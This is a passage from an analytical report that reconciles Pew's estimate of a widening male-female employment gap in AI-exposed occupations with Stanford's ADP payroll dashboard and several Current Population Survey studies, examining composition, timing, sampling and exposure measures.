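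A rough calculation converts Pew's result to an annual rate that can be compared with the payroll figures. If the most and least exposed fifths are about two points apart on Pew's scale, Pew's lines imply that the number of men per woman grew about 12% more in the most exposed fifth than in the least. That is a little under two percentage points a year over the roughly six years between the midpoints of Pew's two periods. The payroll figures differ in the same direction, but the gap of 0.6 points a year (2.0 minus 1.4) is only about a third as large.

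The mismatch is far larger if Pew's gap opened only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The midpoint of Pew's later period is less than two years after the release, so the gap would have had to widen by about six points a year, ten times the payroll figure. Either much of Pew's gap opened before the release, or it comes from workers the payroll figures for 22- to 25-year-olds don't cover.

### How much occupational composition explains

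The Stanford researchers concluded that AI-related differences between young men and women come mainly from the jobs they hold. Of the young women in the sample, 43.8% worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 21.2% in the next fifth, compared with 32.4% and 18.1% of young men. The researchers described the gaps as "not noticeably correlated with AI exposure" in material quoted by Lichtenberg, but on the dashboard they noted some evidence of a larger gap in the more exposed occupations.

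Composition explains why AI-exposed occupations matter more for young women's total employment, but it doesn't explain why women trailed men in every fifth. Lichtenberg attributed most of the overall gap to composition, but the published figures don't seem to support that.

By a rough estimate, the different distribution of young women and men across the exposure fifths accounts for only about a third of young women's shortfall. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three, according to the August 2026 revision of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If those rates had applied equally to both sexes, women's employment would have fallen by about 4% and men's by less than 1%, because a larger share of women worked in the two most exposed fifths. That difference in distribution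 alone would have produced a gap of about three percentage points. But compounding the annual rates in the table over the same 43 months gives a gap between the sexes of five to seven points within the most and least exposed fifths.

Men and women hold different occupations within each fifth, which may explain some of the rest. In ADP's records, the largest occupation in the least exposed fifth is moving freight and stock by hand for men, and cleaning and housekeeping for women. In the most exposed fifth, software developers are among the five largest occupations for men but not for women, whose five largest include accountants and human resources specialists. Employment in a fifth can therefore grow at different rates for men and women even if it grows at the same rate for both within every occupation. Pew avoids this problem by comparing men and women within occupations, which the dashboard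 doesn't do.

Composition probably matters less in the country as a whole than in the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths in three sources:

| Source, 2022 | Women | Men | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP sample | 65.8% | 50.8% | 15.0 |
| CPS | 37.8% | 31.4% | 6.4 |
| American Community Survey | 41.4% | 34.0% | 7.4 |

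The American Community Survey (ACS) is the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Young women's extra concentration in exposed work is less than half as large in both household surveys as in the ADP sample, so composition should have a correspondingly smaller effect.

The ADP sample also has a smaller share of its young workers in education, health and public administration than the ACS does (16% compared with 24%). Hiring in education and health has driven women's job gains nationally, so the sample's smaller share of workers in these sectors may be one reason young women trail men in it.

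### The research behind the dashboard

The dashboard extends the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which covers age rather than sex. Its main result is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall. The difference arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay has changed little.

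The team tested this age result against several other explanations by comparing job growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

- With no adjustments, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth.
- Adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates leaves the figure at 17.8 points.
- Adjusting for remote work gives 15.2 or 17.3 points, depending on the measure.
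- Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9.1 points, which is only weakly significant.

The last result is hard to interpret because education could be a separate cause or, if AI is best at knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, part of how AI affects jobs. In a slightly different sample, the unadjusted figure is 19.3 points. Leaving out technology firms reduces it to 16.6, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes it.

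None of these published checks concerns the gap between men and women. Remote work, for example, could have little effect on the age result and still affect women more than men in the same occupation.

The paper's headline figure rose with each version, from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in November and 19% in August 2026. Part of the increase comes from a change of method, because the first two figures were adjusted for what was happening at each firm and the latest isn't. Without that adjustment, the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

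The firm-adjusted estimates weakened after Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen improved how they matched ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles from workers' own records. Under the original sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth fell from about 11% to 5% and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next fifth held up. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledged that this raises questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it applies outside the sample. An update in February 2026 had already found that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024.

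### Why Pew and the payroll data might differ

Several differences between the two analyses could explain why Pew's gap widens so much more with exposure. Researchers have examined most of them for the age result, but not for the gap between men and women.

Pew's main result isn't limited to young workers, who are a small part of the workforce. If its gap comes from people over 30, the growth rates for 22- to 25-year-olds would miss it. The available evidence doesn't favour age as the explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also charted employment for men and women separately in each age group, and described the results as similar to the overall pattern, in which exposure makes little difference to older workers. If neither older men's nor older women's employment varies much with exposure, the gap between them can't vary much either. The dashboard has the same breakdown for older workers,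 so age is the easiest difference to check.

Pew's comparison starts in 2017–19, while Stanford's growth rates start in November 2022. If men pulled ahead in exposed occupations before late 2022, Pew's comparison would show the change and Stanford's dashboard would not. This looks like the most promising explanation for the difference between the two, because the gap would otherwise have had to open very quickly. Splitting the Stanford team's records from 2018 onwards by sex would test this directly.

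Unlike the CPS, the Canaries paper's main sample includes only full-time employees of firms that were ADP clients throughout the period, and very few of those firms have fewer than ten workers. If women in exposed occupations lost mainly part-time jobs, the losses would lower Pew's count but not the payroll count. The researchers found that adding part-time and temporary workers made little difference to the age result.

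The team also compared ADP's records with household surveys. In the American Community Survey (ACS), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The ADP difference for the same years was 13.2 points. The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the difference is 21.3 points in the ACS and 23.1 in ADP. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew 24.5 points more in the most exposed fifth according to the ACS, but 7.4 points less according to ADP. A revision to the ACS weights accounts for about half of the 24.5 points.

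If anything, that disagreement makes Pew's result harder to explain. Women often hold the exposed jobs in schools and hospitals, so a household survey should show them faring better in exposed work than ADP's data do. Yet Pew used a household survey and found the larger gap.

The CPS samples too few young workers to settle the question for them. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and between 30 and 63 customer service representatives of the same age. Estimates for such small groups often change by 20% or more from one month to the next.

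**Education.** Nearly all of Pew's gap comes from workers without a bachelor's degree, and Stanford didn't publish growth rates by sex and education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. This split extended to workers up to age 30. Exposure made less difference in occupations where more than 70% have degrees. These results fit Pew's finding that exposure is associated with falling employment for women without degrees and makes little difference among graduates. They don't fit the steep rise Pew found for men without degrees, although the payroll data combine both sexes and classify occupations, not individuals, by education.

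Pew and the dashboard rank some important occupations differently by AI exposure. Financial managers score far higher than bank tellers on Pew's scale, but the dashboard places them one quintile lower than tellers. The Stanford team repeated its age analysis with five other exposure measures, and each time young people's employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed quintile. A gap between men and women could be more sensitive to the choice of measure, because it depends on where a few large, mostly female clerical occupations rank.

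Running Pew's within-occupation comparison on the ADP records would remove several of these differences, because it would use the same occupations, ages and exposure scores as Pew. Starting the comparison in 2018 would also nearly match Pew's baseline. Any remaining gap would then have to come from the kinds of workers and employers in each source.

### Studies that use the Current Population Survey

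*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the same survey as Pew but reports a different pattern for men and women. It compares October 2022 to March 2023 with October 2024 to March 2025, for people aged 18 to 64 in 513 occupations. It measures how much each occupation's exposure rose as AI improved, rather than using a single exposure score. The researchers had two language models estimate what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could do at five stages of development, from the software that preceded ChatGPT to autonomous agents. Their main measure is the increase from the first stage to the third, when models could handle images as well as text.

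The analysis then compares each occupation's change in employment with its increase in exposure. It adjusts for the make-up of the occupation's workforce, including its share of women, and for the type of work, such as routine office tasks or manual labour. Occupations with larger increases in exposure had lower employment growth, higher unemployment and shorter hours. These associations were stronger among men than among women, and stronger among workers under 30 and over 50.

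Timing could again explain why Pew found that men did better in exposed occupations, even if AI exposure has been worse for men since late 2022. Both of the study's six-month periods fall almost entirely within Pew's later period, so any gains men made between 2017–19 and late 2022 would count in Pew's result but not in the study's. Men could have moved well ahead in exposed occupations by 2022 and lost some of that lead since. The payroll data don't support such a loss, though, because they show young women falling slightly further behind in exposed work after 2022.

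The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The statement about men combines several outcomes, so it could reflect unemployment and hours more than the number of men at work. The study also relates employment to the *increase* in exposure, whereas Pew uses the level. Data entry keyers, for instance, are among the 40 occupations with the smallest increases according to one of the two models, probably because older software could already do much of their work.

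Its data are noisy too. The change in employment between the two periods has a standard deviation of nearly 29% across occupations, far more than anyone would expect from real changes in two years. The researchers warn that the CPS isn't designed to represent individual occupations, and that their standard errors may be too small because the calculation doesn't fully account for how the survey selects households.

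In a 2026 report for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the government's employment projections with a combined exposure score, which Yin and Ogut later rebuilt using other chat records. The combined score predicted the projections, but Eloundou's task ratings alone did not. A one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, which is a typical difference between occupations, was associated with a difference of 0.70 percentage points in projected growth.

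Yin and Ogut found that reweighting the conversations to match the workforce removed 45% of this association, leaving 0.38 points. With or without reweighting, the result concerns what government economists expect to happen, so it can't confirm or contradict Pew's estimate of how men's and women's employment has already changed.

Yin and Ogut's estimates for past employment, based on the American Community Survey, are very small. Employment after 2022 was 0.12 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure when exposure was measured with the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points lower with the latest data. These figures combine men and women, so they are compatible with a larger gap between the sexes only if one sex's gains largely offset the other's losses.

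### Did exposed occupations grow?

Pew found that employment rose in the most exposed occupations, and payroll data also show this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown 1.1% a year since November 2022, for workers of all ages. But it grew faster in the least exposed fifth, by 2.0% a year. Pew found the reverse order, with employment falling slightly in the least exposed occupations.

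The payroll figures probably overstate growth in both the most and least exposed occupations, because firms that stay in business and keep the same payroll company for years tend to be doing well. Total employment in the Canaries paper's main sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in national payrolls. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, but that would be closer to 1% if the sample had grown only as fast as national payrolls. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to June 2026, while employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 0.6%.

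Other studies differ on whether exposure goes with growth:

- The Budget Lab at Yale, which uses the CPS, found little relationship between exposure and total employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) adjusted for other differences between occupations and reached the same conclusion.
- Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who also used the CPS, found no overall effect of AI on employment.
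- Johnston and Makridis (2026), using US data up to 2024, found that employment rose more in exposed sectors, the result closest to Pew's.
- *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found that employment fell where exposure had risen most.

The Economic Policy Institute found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. Unemployment has still risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees. The institute took this as a sign that AI is probably not the main problem, since young workers without degrees are much less exposed to it.

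Most of these results can be true together. A finding of no relationship between exposure and employment means that exposed occupations grew about as fast as others, not that they stopped growing. The results also depend on the starting date. If exposed occupations expanded quickly between 2019 and 2022 and more slowly since, Pew's long comparison would show strong growth at the top of the exposure scale, while studies that begin in late 2022 would show little or none.
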